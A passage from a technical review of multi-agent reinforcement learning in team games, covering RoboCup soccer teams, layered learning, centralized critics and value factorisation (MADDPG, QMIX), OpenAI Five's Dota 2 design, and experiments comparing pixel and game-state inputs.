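To test the design, the researchers played a team with flexible positions and set plays against an otherwise identical team with rigid positions and no set plays. The flexible team won 34 of 38 games, lost one and drew three, and scored 223 goals to 82. Hand-designed teamwork alone had a large effect, although the test does not separate the effect of flexible positions from that of set plays.

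The agreement also complicates DeepMind's description of RoboCup teams as centrally controlled. Each player chose its own actions, as the simulator required, and the shared plan gave the team some of the benefits of central control without the communication that central control needs. The team did have small central elements, such as a captain who assigned defenders to opponents and a coach program that in 1999 announced the ball's exact position when play stopped.

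### Championship results and their causes

The team from Carnegie Mellon University, CMUnited, used layered learning and the locker-room agreement in each of the first three RoboCup competitions.

| Year | Teams in the simulation league | CMUnited's result | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 29 | Semi-finalist | – |
| 1998 | 34 | Champion | 66–0 |
| 1999 | 37 | Champion | 110–0 |

Stone and Veloso present these results as supporting evidence, not proof, because a competition cannot isolate the effect of one part of a team. They also credit the low-level skills that their colleague Patrick Riley wrote.

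The published description of the 1999 team gives good reason for that caution. In *The CMUnited-99 Champion Simulator Team*, Stone, Riley and Veloso explain that a player planned interceptions by simulating the ball's future positions and looking for one it could reach in time. This method differed from the neural network, which the researchers had trained on an early version of the server that gave players no information about the ball's speed. A player with the ball followed an ordered list of rules that the researchers had written. It would pass to a teammate with a much better shot, otherwise run special code if it had broken through the defense, otherwise shoot if the shot was good enough, and so on. The team still used the decision tree for passing, retrained on practice games, to determine which teammates the rules could consider.

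Most of the goals came from the code for breakaways. A dribbling player normally alternates between kicking and running, so defenders can catch up. The breakaway code had the player kick the ball further ahead and run several steps before touching it again. The player then shot when even a perfect goalkeeper would have little or no time to spare. The researchers wrote this code after noticing in recordings of earlier competitions that teams were missing these chances.

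Such hand-written knowledge can also fail when an opponent does something unexpected. The breakaway code assumed that the opponent nearest the goal was the goalkeeper. At RoboCup-99, the team Zeng99 placed a defender behind its goalkeeper, so the CMUnited players based their calculations on the wrong player. The real goalkeeper stopped many shots as a result, though CMUnited still won 11–0.

The researchers also entered their 1998 champion again in 1999, almost unchanged. It won three games, lost two and drew one. Its successor, which had the same overall structure of layers, roles and formations, won all eight of its games. The comparison is imperfect because rivals had been able to study the 1998 team's published code, and changes to the simulator put the old team at some disadvantage. Still, the results suggest that the 1999 title depended heavily on the better skills and rules within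 the decomposition, not on the decomposition alone.

### Learning one decision in keepaway

Full soccer teams differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which part made one better than another. Keepaway, the practice game that Stone and colleagues studied in 2005, allows a fairer comparison between learning and hand-coding. In the basic version, three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers in a 20-by-20-meter square. A round ends when the takers get the ball or it leaves the square.

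The researchers supplied the players' skills, such as moving into open space. Keepers without the ball followed a fixed rule for when to go to the ball and when to get open. Only the keeper with the ball had a choice. It could hold the ball or pass to one of its two teammates. Its 13 inputs included each player's distance from the center of the square and angles that measured how open each passing lane was.

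A keeper's reward was the time that passed while it carried out its last choice, so its total reward was the length of time that the keepers kept the ball. The learning method, Sarsa(λ), estimates Q(s, a), the further possession time to expect after action a in situation s. In its simplest form, each new experience changes the estimate as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

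Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the keeper actually chooses in it, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a keeper expects 80 more time steps of possession if it holds the ball. It holds for one step, then decides to pass, which it expects to give 95 more steps, for a total of 96. With α at 0.125, the value used in keepaway, the estimate for holding rises by an eighth of the difference, from 80 to 82. The λ in the name determines how much of each correction also goes to earlier choices. It made little difference here, and the researchers mostly set it to zero.

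A keeper never meets the same 13 numbers twice, so it must apply what it has learned to similar situations. The researchers divided the range of each input into intervals, about 3 meters wide for distances and 10 degrees for angles, and repeated this 32 times with slightly different starting points. Two similar situations share most of their intervals, so a correction for one also changes the estimate for the other. People chose the inputs and the interval widths.

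After about 25 hours of simulated play, the keepers, each learning separately, held the ball for 9.6 to 11.1 seconds on average, depending on the training run. Keepers who chose at random averaged 6.1 seconds, and keepers who always held the ball averaged 4.9. A simple hand-coded policy lasted 8.2 seconds, and the best of about 30 settings of its two parameters reached 9.6. Learning clearly beat the untuned hand-coded policy and did about as well as the tuned one.

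The comparison changed with the size of the square. For each size, the researchers trained new keepers six times and averaged the results.

| Square (meters) | Hand-coded policy (seconds) | Learned policies (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| 25 × 25 | 15.4 | 14.8 |
| 20 × 20 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| 15 × 15 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

A keeper's obvious plan is to wait for the takers to come close and then pass to the open teammate. This works well with plenty of space, but in a small square, keepers who followed it passed too often and lost the ball. The learned keepers held the ball until the takers were almost upon them, then passed toward the far side, where both teammates tended to be. If the intended receiver missed the ball, the other could often still get it. Nobody had programmed them to do this, so the hand-made skills left the players some room to learn tactics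 of their own.

In one further experiment, keepers who used only the five inputs from the hand-coded policy learned as well as those with all 13, but adding two random numbers to the 13 made some training runs fail badly. A designer therefore need not find the smallest set of features, but must keep out irrelevant ones. In another experiment, one new keeper with two trained teammates learned much faster than three new keepers learning together, but the final policies were about equally good.

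The keepers needed only a few thousand rounds, far less practice than the FTW agents' years of play. Much of the difference comes from the size of the problem, since the keepers started with working skills and only had to learn to choose among three options. Keepaway is good evidence that hand-written skills make learning quick, but it doesn't show whether the same learners could have acquired those skills themselves.

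The Brainstormers, a German team led by Martin Riedmiller and later including Thomas Gabel, relied more on learning. According to Stone and colleagues, the team used reinforcement learning for kicking, intercepting and dribbling, and for cooperation between two attackers facing one or two defenders. Its neural network took in all the sensor information instead of a short list of distances and angles. By 2003, the team had extended the method to three attackers against four defenders. It still divided soccer into skills and attacking situations, but it aimed to build a whole team through reinforcement learning.

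### Relearning where the skills meet

In the original form of layered learning, the designer freezes each layer once the player has learned it. This keeps the next learning problem small, but a skill that works well alone may not work well with the next one. A robot might learn to kick well from a standstill, then fall over when it tries to kick after walking to the ball. Letting both skills keep changing avoids this mismatch, but the learner must then adjust many more parameters at once.

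In *Overlapping Layered Learning*, MacAlpine and Stone (2018) sought a compromise by keeping most of what the robot has learned fixed and retraining only the part where two skills meet, which they call the seam. Their University of Texas at Austin team, UT Austin Villa, played in RoboCup's 3D simulation league. Players there are simulated humanoid robots with 22 joints, so even standing up and walking are difficult.

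The 2014 team learned 19 behaviors in six levels, with more than 500 adjustable numbers in total. The researchers used an evolutionary search method that tries many sets of numbers, keeps the best, and concentrates the next round of trials around them. The search took 705,000 trials. It ran for about five days on a cluster of computers and would have taken about a year and a half on one. The layers overlapped in three ways:

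- **Combining skills learned separately.** A robot learned to kick from a standing start and, separately, to walk up to the ball. It then relearned parts of the kick while doing both. For the quickest kick, it had to adjust only two numbers, which set where it should stand relative to the ball.
- **Reopening part of an old skill while learning something new.** To score from a kickoff, one robot must touch the ball lightly before another shoots. The pair relearned where to stand and at the same time learned a new number, the moment of the first touch.
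- **Returning to an earlier skill.** The robots learned to get up after a fall so that they could practice walking. Once they walked well, they relearned getting up so that they could walk away without falling again.

For the quick kick, MacAlpine and Stone compared the approaches using five training runs for each. Relearning the two position numbers worked better than either freezing the walk and then learning the whole kick or learning the walk and kick together. Their earlier attempts to learn kicks directly with the walk had failed because the robot stopped in a slightly different place each time. The comparison is more careful evidence for a decomposition than the two genetic programming teams provide, although it covers only one motor skill.

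UT Austin Villa won the 2014 title in a field of 12 teams, scoring 52 goals in 15 games and conceding none. The program's strategy, including formations and role assignment, was mostly unchanged from the previous year, when the team finished second, so the new low-level skills are the most likely cause of the improvement. MacAlpine and Stone then removed some of these skills and played 1,000 games against each of the top three teams of 2013. The table gives the average winning margin in goals.

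| Opponent (2013 version) | Full 2014 team | No attempt to score from kickoffs | Dribbling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo3D | 2.73 | 2.06 | 1.79 |
| UT Austin Villa | 1.53 | 1.23 | 0.83 |
| FC Portugal | 3.95 | 3.15 | 1.59 |

The kicks and the kickoff routine helped. In 2011, the team had tried to add kicking without overlapping layers, and its results got worse. The researchers also repeated the learning process on robots with different bodies, such as longer legs or added toes, and every type beat the 2013 teams on average. The same decomposition therefore worked for several bodies without being redesigned for each.

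However, 18 of the 19 behaviors were things a single robot does, such as walking, kicking and getting up. The kickoff was the only one that two robots learned together. The designers decided who goes where and who plays which role, as they had in CMUnited. The 2014 title is strong evidence for dividing up the control of a robot's body, but much weaker evidence about whether people should divide up teamwork.

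### The designer's part

Stone and Veloso list the need for a ready-made decomposition among the main limitations of their method, so they call it a paradigm rather than an algorithm. The designer also has to choose a learning algorithm for each layer. Stone and Veloso suggest that another program might one day propose decompositions, and layered learning could test how well each one works. The closest attempt they knew of had handled only problems with about 100 states.

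Eighteen years later, MacAlpine and Stone reported much the same limitation. A person still had to divide the skills into layers and decide which parameters to freeze and which to retrain, and they left automating both choices to future work. Overlapping layers let a robot correct a poor fit between two skills, but they can't make up for a poor choice of skills. Testing that choice would require training teams on the same task with different amounts of human help, as Whiteson and colleagues did for keepaway in 2005.

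## The case for central training and game-state input

Researchers can reject hand-made subtasks without accepting the restrictions that DeepMind placed on its Capture the Flag agents. In this view, players should learn their own behavior, but hiding information from them during training or making them read a screen has no benefit. Most training takes place in a simulator, which stores every player's position and can pass information between players freely. A team whose players must act on separate views in a match can still share positions and other information during training.

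The strongest evidence for this view is OpenAI Five, a team of learned players that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Its success shows how far learning from game-state features can go with enough computing power. The win is weaker evidence about how to train players with separate views, because OpenAI Five's players shared nearly everything they saw.

### One controller for the whole team

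Central control is the most direct way to use every player's information. A single learner chooses all the actions, so no player has to adapt to teammates who are changing at the same time. Besides requiring communication, this is difficult because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. An FTW agent chooses among 540 actions, so a controller for two such players chooses among 540 × 540 = 291,600, for three about 157 million, and for five about 46 trillion. A learner that had to estimate the value of each joint action separately could try only a tiny fraction of them.

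A controller can save work when some players barely affect each other. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes coordination graphs, which split the team's reward into terms that each involve only a few players. A goalkeeper and a distant forward might never appear in the same term. The controller then compares far fewer combinations of actions, but someone must first specify which players depend on each other, which can take a lot of knowledge of the game.

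### A critic that sees every player

The usual compromise is central training with separate execution, in which only the learning procedure uses everyone's information. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, did this with a central critic and called their method MADDPG, for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient. If θ_i stands for the adjustable numbers in player i's policy, training changes them in the direction

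∇J(θ_i) = E[ ∇ log π_i(a_i | o_i) × Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N) ]

- π_i(a_i | o_i) is the probability that player i takes action a_i after observing o_i.
- Q_i is the critic's estimate of player i's return.
- x contains the observations of all N players, and can include other facts about the game.
- a_1 to a_N are the actions of all the players.
- ∇ is the change in θ_i that raises a quantity fastest, and E is the average over experience.

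The policy thus becomes more likely to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values. MADDPG uses a version of this formula for policies that output a single action instead of a probability for each action.

In the earlier example, the midfielder's long pass to the left fails because a teammate has started running to the right. An independent learner registers only that the pass failed. A central critic also receives the teammate's action, so it can learn that the pass works when the teammate runs left and fails otherwise. Lowe and colleagues argue more generally that, given everyone's actions, the chance of each next state no longer depends on the policies that chose those actions, so the environment is stationary even while the players learn. This removes only part of the problem, because the return also depends on what the teammates will do later in the match, which still changes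 as they learn.

The critic should also make learning less noisy. Suppose N players each choose between two actions at random, and the team gets a reward only if all of them choose the first. Lowe and colleagues show that a single trial moves the policies in the right direction with probability 0.5^N, which is 1 in 4 for two players and 1 in 1,024 for ten. The players learn nothing from the other trials, which bring no reward. A critic that takes the teammates' actions as input doesn't have to treat them as random, so it can make better use of a success, but it can't make the first success come sooner.

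Lowe and colleagues tested the method on small games with positions and similar features as input. In one, a speaker knew which of three colored landmarks was the target, and a listener who did not know had to go there. After 25,000 practice rounds, listeners trained with MADDPG reached the target 84% of the time, compared with 32% for the best of five methods without a central critic. Listeners trained with the other methods learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. According to the researchers, this happens because a speaker who sends the right signal still loses reward if the listener goes the wrong way, so neither gets a consistent reason to improve.

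The benefit was much smaller in a game where players had to spread out to cover several landmarks. With six players, the average distance to a landmark was almost the same with MADDPG (3.345) as without it (3.350), though collisions fell by 14%. These results suggest the critic matters most when one player's action is useful only if another responds to it correctly.

The critic's input grows in proportion to the number of players, far more slowly than the number of joint actions, but Lowe and colleagues still called this growth a drawback. According to Amato, by 2024 researchers had largely stopped using MADDPG because newer methods such as MAPPO often performed better, but they had widely adopted the central critic.

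### Dividing the team's value

MADDPG's critic rates actions that the policies have chosen. Q-learning has no separate policy and picks the action with the highest estimated value, which for a team brings back the problem of comparing all the joint actions. *QMIX* (2018) avoids most of those comparisons. Each player a has its own value estimate Q_a, based on its own observations and actions, and a mixing network combines these estimates into a value for the whole team, Q_tot. The mixing network has to obey one rule:

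∂Q_tot / ∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every player a

Raising one player's value can never lower the team's value, Q_tot. So if each player picks its highest-valued action, together they pick the joint action with the highest Q_tot. Five players with 540 actions each then compare 2,700 values instead of 46 trillion.

To enforce the rule, the mixing network multiplies the players' values only by weights of zero or more. Another network sets those weights from the full state of the game, so a player's choice can count more in some situations than in others. The players don't need either network after training.

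The rule limits which games QMIX can represent. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and the team receives these payoffs:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 1 | 8 |

B is the better choice whatever the partner does. If each player's own value is 0 for A and 1 for B, the mixing network must map (0, 0) to 0, (0, 1) and (1, 0) to 1, and (1, 1) to 8. Raising either player's value never lowers the result, so QMIX can represent this table exactly.

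An older method, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds up the players' values, so it can't represent the table. A sum requires a player's switch from A to B to add the same amount whatever the partner does, but here it adds 1 if the partner chose A and 7 if the partner chose B. Rashid and colleagues showed that this error can reduce the team's reward. In their test, player 1 first chose between this table and another that always gave a reward of 7. VDN estimated the value of both players choosing B at 6.51, so player 1 chose the other table and the team received 7. QMIX correctly estimated the value at 8, and the team received 8.

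Changing a single payoff, from 0 to 2, produces a table that QMIX can't represent:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 2 | 1 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 1 | 8 |

Now A is better if the partner chooses A, and B is better if the partner chooses B, so no pair of own values fits the table. If player 1's own value for B is at least as high as for A, then under the rule the team's value can't fall when player 1 switches from A to B. But if player 2 has chosen A, that switch lowers the payoff from 2 to 1. If player 1's own value for A is higher, the team's value can't fall when player 1 switches from B to A. But if player 2 has chosen B, that switch lowers the payoff from 8 to 1.

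If all four combinations are equally common in training, the closest fit under the rule gives 8 to the best combination and about 1.33 to each of the others. QMIX is then wrong about three payoffs, but both players still choose B. But Rashid and colleagues cite later work by Mahajan and others on cases where the rule could keep QMIX from learning the best policy. The two defenders who do well only if they go the same way face this kind of problem, since the best move for each depends on what the other does at the same moment.

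Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX on 14 combat scenarios in StarCraft II with up to 27 units, each with its own decision-maker. Each unit received features of nearby units, such as their distance, health and type, and only the mixing network had access to the full state. QMIX had the highest average win rate of the four methods in the full comparison. But extra information during training doesn't guarantee a better team. COMA, which has a central critic, did clearly worse than independent Q-learning. The researchers attribute this to COMA's less efficient use of experience.

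### What OpenAI Five's players received

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities and makes it stronger by collecting gold and experience. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other base, usually after about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a team for this game. Each hero acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per game.

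At each of these steps, a hero received about 16,000 numbers from the game engine. They described up to 189 units and buildings, giving each one's position, direction, recent health, attack damage and speed. For heroes, they also included level, items and the time until each ability would be ready again. Small grids described the terrain and the map as a whole. This input was not much smaller than an FTW agent's image, which contained 21,168 numbers. But every number from the game engine already had a fixed meaning, so a hero had to learn what to do about an enemy at a certain distance without also having to learn what an enemy looks like.

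Berner and colleagues gave two reasons for not using pixels. They wanted to study strategy and planning instead of vision, and rendering every frame of every training game would have required many times as much computation. OpenAI (2018) had estimated that rendering alone would require thousands of graphics processors, but wrote that its method did not depend on game-state features. The computing demand is a strong reason for a project of this size to leave vision out of the experiment, but it is not evidence that vision would have made no difference to how the team played.

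The features gave the heroes an advantage over people because each hero received, all at once and at every step, facts that people have to gather by moving their view around the map and clicking on units. But the features also left out some information that people can see on the screen. An early version did not include the areas where one hero's projectiles rain down. Heroes learned to walk out of these areas because their health was falling, but not to avoid walking in. Berner and colleagues believed that such differences did not seriously bias comparisons with human players, but they did not test this.

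Features also took continuing work. The log of major changes during training has 15 dated entries after the start, and ten of them record changes to what the heroes could observe. In August 2018, for instance, the researchers removed observations they labeled "cheating". The game's publisher, Valve, also added a faster way to read the game state. An agent that learns from the screen needs none of this, and it can't receive facts that the game hides from human players.

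### One network, five heroes

OpenAI Five used one neural network with about 159 million parameters, most of them in a recurrent layer. Five identical copies ran during a game, one for each hero. Each copy kept its own memory and received an extra input that identified its hero.

Separate copies kept the number of choices manageable. The average number of available actions ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero. Even with 8,000 actions per hero, a controller that compared every combination for five heroes would have to consider about 3 × 10^19 combinations.

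The partial-view problem was mild in Dota 2, however, because the game shows each player everything that any teammate can see. The five copies therefore had nearly identical inputs. Each could always read its teammates' positions and health, whereas a Capture the Flag player loses sight of a teammate by turning away. Each could also often predict its teammates' actions, because they all ran the same network.

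OpenAI wrote in 2018 that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel, but the final design did pass information between heroes during play. Before the recurrent layer, the system compared part of the processed input across all five copies of the network and gave every copy the largest value at each position. The researchers added this step so that each copy could respond to the few inputs that differed between heroes. It did not let heroes compose messages.

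### Rewards and team spirit

Like the FTW agents, the heroes earned rewards for many events besides winning. Each hero received 5 for a win, 6 for a destroyed enemy barracks, −1 for dying and 0.006 for each unit of gold. The researchers chose these values once, from their own knowledge of the game, and made only small adjustments later. They also subtracted the opposing team's average reward and gave less weight to late events, because heroes become so powerful that late rewards would otherwise dominate.

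The researchers called the balance between a hero's own reward and the team's "team spirit". If ρ_i is hero i's own reward, ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes and τ is the team spirit, then the hero receives

r_i = (1 − τ) ρ_i + τ ρ̄

Suppose a hero dies, for a reward of −1, so that a teammate can escape with 500 gold, for a reward of 3. Ignoring all other rewards, the team's average is (−1 + 3) / 5 = 0.4. With τ at 0, the hero who died receives −1 and has no reason to do it again. With τ at 0.3 that hero receives −0.58, and with τ at 1 it receives 0.4. The hero's reward for the sacrifice is positive once τ is above about 0.71.

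Team spirit (τ) changes how rewards are divided among the five heroes but leaves the team's total the same. At 1, the heroes share every reward equally, which fits the team's goal but makes it hard to link a reward to one hero's actions. OpenAI therefore increased τ during training, from 0.3 to 1 for the team that played the world champions. In smaller experiments, heroes with τ at 0 improved fastest at the very beginning, and those with τ at 0.5 did best soon afterward. The researchers expected 1 to be best late in training but did not test that. Team spirit also directly rewards helping teammates, so a hero's sacrifice is not an example of cooperation emerging without a designed reward for it.

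Berner and colleagues also trained a team on wins and losses alone. It learned much more slowly than a team with the full rewards but still reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a hand-written bot about 105. The FTW researchers' win-only agents stayed close to random play. Berner and colleagues calculate an agent's time horizon as H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the time per step and γ is the discount factor. By this formula, the horizon was about 7 seconds for an FTW agent and about an hour for the win-only Dota team. The games differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion, but the result supports the suspicion that heavy discounting, not the rarity of wins alone, held back the win-only FTW agents.

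### The scripted parts

The network controlled movement, fighting and most other decisions, but hand-written rules still handled four tasks:

- the order in which heroes improved their abilities;
- which items they bought;
- which items they kept ready for use;
- the courier, a unit that carries items to the heroes.

Before each match, a separate program chose the heroes using the network's estimates of which line-ups would win. The team could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and matches excluded a few items that let one player control several units. The choice of heroes mattered a lot. In August 2018, OpenAI won two games against a team of very strong players, then lost the third after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it.

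Most of the scripts were left over from the beginning of the project, and the researchers gradually replaced some of them with learned behavior. One was the script for buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero at once. When the network first took over this decision, it made worse choices than the script had. The rest of its strategy then adapted to games with many bad buybacks, and the team's overall skill dropped. The researchers solved this by using the learned version in a slowly increasing share of training games. UT Austin Villa had a similar problem in robot soccer, where changing one skill could disrupt another that depended on it.

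OpenAI also gave some instructions about positioning, because early teams tended to move as a group of five and neglect the rest of the map. During training, it assigned each hero at random to certain lanes, the main paths between the bases, and took away reward when the hero left them. A later test showed that this had made little difference.

### Training and matches

OpenAI trained the team for 180 days spread over ten months, using about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. OpenAI (2019) put the team's experience at about 45,000 years of games against itself, whereas the 30 FTW agents had about 128 years combined. The team played one game in five against an older version of itself so that it would not forget how to beat other styles of play.

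Some of that computing went into adapting the team to new versions of the game and to design changes. The researchers then trained a new team from scratch with the final design. Training took only two months and about a fifth of the computing, and the new team won more than 98% of its games against the team that had beaten the world champions.

OpenAI Five lost both of its games against professionals at Dota 2's world championship in August 2018. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, twice, in 38 and 21 minutes. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the typical human time of 250, so speed alone is unlikely to explain the result.

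Anyone could play against the team online from April 18 to 21. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before the main game had started, but its win rate without those games was still 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams accounted for its 42 losses. These games are better evidence of general skill than the two against OG because thousands of teams had a chance to find a weakness, though they had little time to study its habits in four days.

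### How OpenAI Five compares on the four choices

OpenAI Five used game-state features as input. Its designers scripted purchases and shaped the rewards in detail, but they did not divide fighting or movement into subtasks. Each hero chose its own action, so control was formally separate. In practice, the five heroes used copies of one network with nearly the same input, which came close to a single controller that chooses five actions without comparing all the combinations.

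OpenAI Five's training was centralized because all five heroes shared a network. The critic was part of the same network as the policy and used the same observations, so it received no hidden information. OpenAI Five's success is therefore not evidence for critics like MADDPG's, which receive information that the player won't have in a match. DeepMind's AlphaStar did use a critic with access to hidden information, and Berner and colleagues reported that this had helped and called it a promising idea for Dota 2.

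OpenAI did not train a comparable team from pixels, or one whose heroes learned independently. The results show that game-state features, a shared network and blended rewards are enough to beat the best human team, given enormous amounts of practice, but not that any one of these choices was necessary.

### Later teams

OpenAI retired the team as a competitor in April 2019. Researchers have since continued this kind of work in other games, including the soccer video game Google Research Football. In 2024, Samvelyan tested TiZero, one of the game's strongest learned teams, using a search program called MADRID. The program divided the pitch into 160 areas by ball position, then varied the situations in each area to find ones where another policy would do better than TiZero. It found many kinds of weakness, including mistakes with the offside rule. Like the FTW agents that lost to two testers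 on a fixed map, TiZero could win most matches and still have weaknesses that ordinary play would rarely reveal.

Researchers still used central training for cooperative agents in 2026, as in Gross and colleagues' work on finding coordination failures. Their agents share only a network, so in this respect they are closer to OpenAI Five than to MADDPG.

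## Whether pixels change what a team must learn

OpenAI gave its Dota 2 heroes game-state features so that the project could study strategy without also studying vision. This makes sense if perception is a separate problem, so that supplying everyone's position only saves a network the work of finding them in the pixels before it decides what to do. The opposing view is that players who see only part of the game have a different task. They must learn to remember where a teammate went, turn to look for them, and infer what they are doing out of sight, which players who always receive everyone's position never need to learn.

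Replacing features with pixels changes the format of the input and often the amount of information in it. An FTW agent sees only the 90 degrees in front of it, whereas the camera in a soccer video game shows many of the players at once. Features can be just as limited as a first-person image, as they were for RoboCup's simulated players. An experiment can therefore show that agents learn slowly from images without showing how limited sight affects them.

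### Images and features in the same soccer game

Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019), in *Google Research Football*, introduced a soccer game for research that offers three kinds of input:

- Pixels, the rendered screen at 1280 × 720, which includes the score and a small map of all the players.
- The "Super Mini Map", four grids of 72 × 96 cells that mark the positions of the agent's team, the opponents, the ball and the player under the agent's control.
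- Floats, a list of 115 numbers such as the players' coordinates and the ball's direction.

The researchers trained agents on each kind of input in full 11-a-side matches against an easy scripted team. For the pixel version, they shrank the screen to 72 × 96 and removed the color. The table gives the average goal difference per match.

| Input | After 100 million steps | After 500 million steps |
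|---|---|---|
| Floats | 2.42 | 5.73 |
| Pixels | −0.82 | 7.18 |
| Mini map | 5.94 | 9.75 |
| Mini map, several frames at once | 7.62 | 12.89 |

After 100 million steps, the pixel agent was still losing while the others were winning. By 500 million, it had overtaken the agent that received floats. The floats agent got the players' coordinates directly, so it should have stayed ahead if the only difference were the work of finding the players in an image. A likely explanation is that images and mini maps, unlike a list of numbers, preserve the layout of the pitch, which convolutional networks are designed to use. The choice of features mattered more than the choice between features and pixels. The best mini-map agent finished about seven goals ahead of the floats agent, while the pixel agent finished only about one and a half ahead.

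These results don't show how a team learns, because the agent controlled one player at a time and a scripted program moved the rest. Kurach and colleagues had to remove an action for switching players because agents used it to hand control back to the script. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) confirms that the original tests treated the game as a single-agent problem. These experiments are also a poor test of limited sight, since the screen includes a map of every player. However, shrinking the screen turned each block of about 13 × 10 pixels into one gray pixel, which probably made the map hard to read.

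The game allows a team-level comparison because researchers can train several players on the same side. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes this option and the same three kinds of input.

### Several learners on one team

*GridToPix* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used a short exercise from the same soccer game. Three learning attackers start near the penalty area and try to score against a scripted defender and goalkeeper. An attempt ends when they score or run out of time, so the best possible average is one goal per attempt. Some attackers learned from images, and others from the positions of the players, the ball and the goal relative to themselves.

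| Reward during training | Goals per attempt, images | Goals per attempt, positions |
|---|---|---|
| Only for scoring | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Also for moving the ball toward the goal | 0.60 | 0.95 |

When rewarded only for scoring, the attackers that learned from images shot straight at the goal, where the goalkeeper stopped the ball, or passed to a teammate who failed to receive it. The extra reward closed much of the gap, so learning from images hurt performance most when useful feedback was rare. Jain and colleagues suggest that learning to see and plan at the same time is unstable because the planning part of the network must keep adjusting as the perceptual part changes. This resembles the problem of learning alongside teammates who are also learning, but it occurs within a single player.

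Their solution was to separate the two tasks. They first trained players on positions and then trained image-based players to copy them. If a is the action the position-based teacher chooses, the copying player learns by reducing

−log π(a | image)

where π is the probability that it would choose the same action from its image. Attackers trained this way scored 0.63 goals per attempt even though their teachers had received a reward only for scoring. The same method helped two agents carry furniture through a building, raising their success rate from 0.8% to 24.6% when the only reward for progress came at the end.

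This is good evidence that separating perception from planning can greatly reduce the training needed, but weaker evidence about how well image-based teams can eventually play. The researchers describe the position-based scores as a loose upper bound, because those players had somewhat different networks and trained until they had almost stopped improving. The image-based players trained for only 8 million steps, while an FTW agent needed about 450 million to reach the level of an average human player.

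*Semantic Tracklets* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2021) separated perception from planning in another way. An object detector finds the players and the ball in each image, and a tracker matches them with the objects in the previous frame. Each learning player then chooses an action based on the recent positions of the objects nearest to it. Within 20 million steps, five players trained this way learned to outscore their opponents in full matches. People had to label objects in images to train the detector, but the players needed no demonstrations of good soccer.

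According to Liu and colleagues, standard networks trained directly on images hardly learned useful policies in complex team games. The FTW agents are an exception, but each practiced for two billion steps, 100 times as many as these soccer players. All five soccer players received the same image, so they didn't have to handle seeing different parts of the pitch.

None of these studies compared a team trained from first-person images with the same team trained from features covering the same field of view. That comparison would separate the effect of pixels from the effect of limited information. The Capture the Flag study doesn't include this comparison either, because all its learning agents used images.

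### The cost of training on images

OpenAI's other reason for avoiding pixels was the computation needed to draw every frame. The amount depends heavily on the game, as Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Sample Factory* with the shooter Doom. Their system runs the game, chooses actions and updates the network in parallel, so that none has to wait long for the others. On a machine with 36 processor cores and one graphics processor, it handled about 146,000 frames per second. They then trained eight agents on a machine with four graphics processors, for a combined 18 years of game experience. Doom's simple graphics make this much easier than it would be in Dota 2, but training competitive agents from pixels no longer requires a large project.

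The Doom agents received images along with readings such as their health and ammunition. They won every match against the game's hardest scripted bots, which had access to the full game state. In a version of Capture the Flag without opponents, pairs of FTW agents captured 37 flags per match, compared with 14 for scripted bots that had the complete map. These results show that good learned behavior can outweigh an information advantage, but not that the information was useless. A learning agent might have used it much better than the bots did.

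Petrenko and colleagues wrote that their agents were still below the level of expert humans, who can also locate an opponent by sounds such as shots or ammunition being picked up. An agent that learns only from the screen lacks this information, however well it learns to see. The Doom agents that trained against one another played only one-against-one duels, so they had no teammates to track.

### What the Capture the Flag networks encoded

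If limited sight changes the task, a well-trained agent should keep track of things it can't currently see. Jaderberg and colleagues looked for this by testing whether the numbers inside the FTW agents' networks contained facts about the game. They used 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Did I see my teammate recently?", and applied each to five points in time, from 20 frames before the current moment to 20 frames after it, which gave 200 facts.

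For each fact, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the answer from the network's internal state:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers in the agent's recurrent networks. The researchers left the agent unchanged and chose the weights w and the constant b to fit examples from 4.5 million game situations. They then tested the probe on other matches.

Each probe's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a random "yes" situation than to a random "no" situation, so guessing would score 50%. On whether both flags were stray, meaning lying away from their bases, the probe scored 91% for the FTW agent and 70% for an agent trained by self-play with Quake's points. During training, facts about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by facts about the opposing base and picking up the flag, and later by facts about tagging and the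 teammate's situation.

Some facts could eventually be read from a single neuron, one number in the network. One neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 matches, this information was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 matches one was enough. A neuron counted as highly selective if its activity gave the right answer at more than 97% of the steps in 100 matches. The FTW agent had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two. This threshold is demanding only for fairly common events. If something happens 3% of the time, always answering "no" is right 97% of the time.

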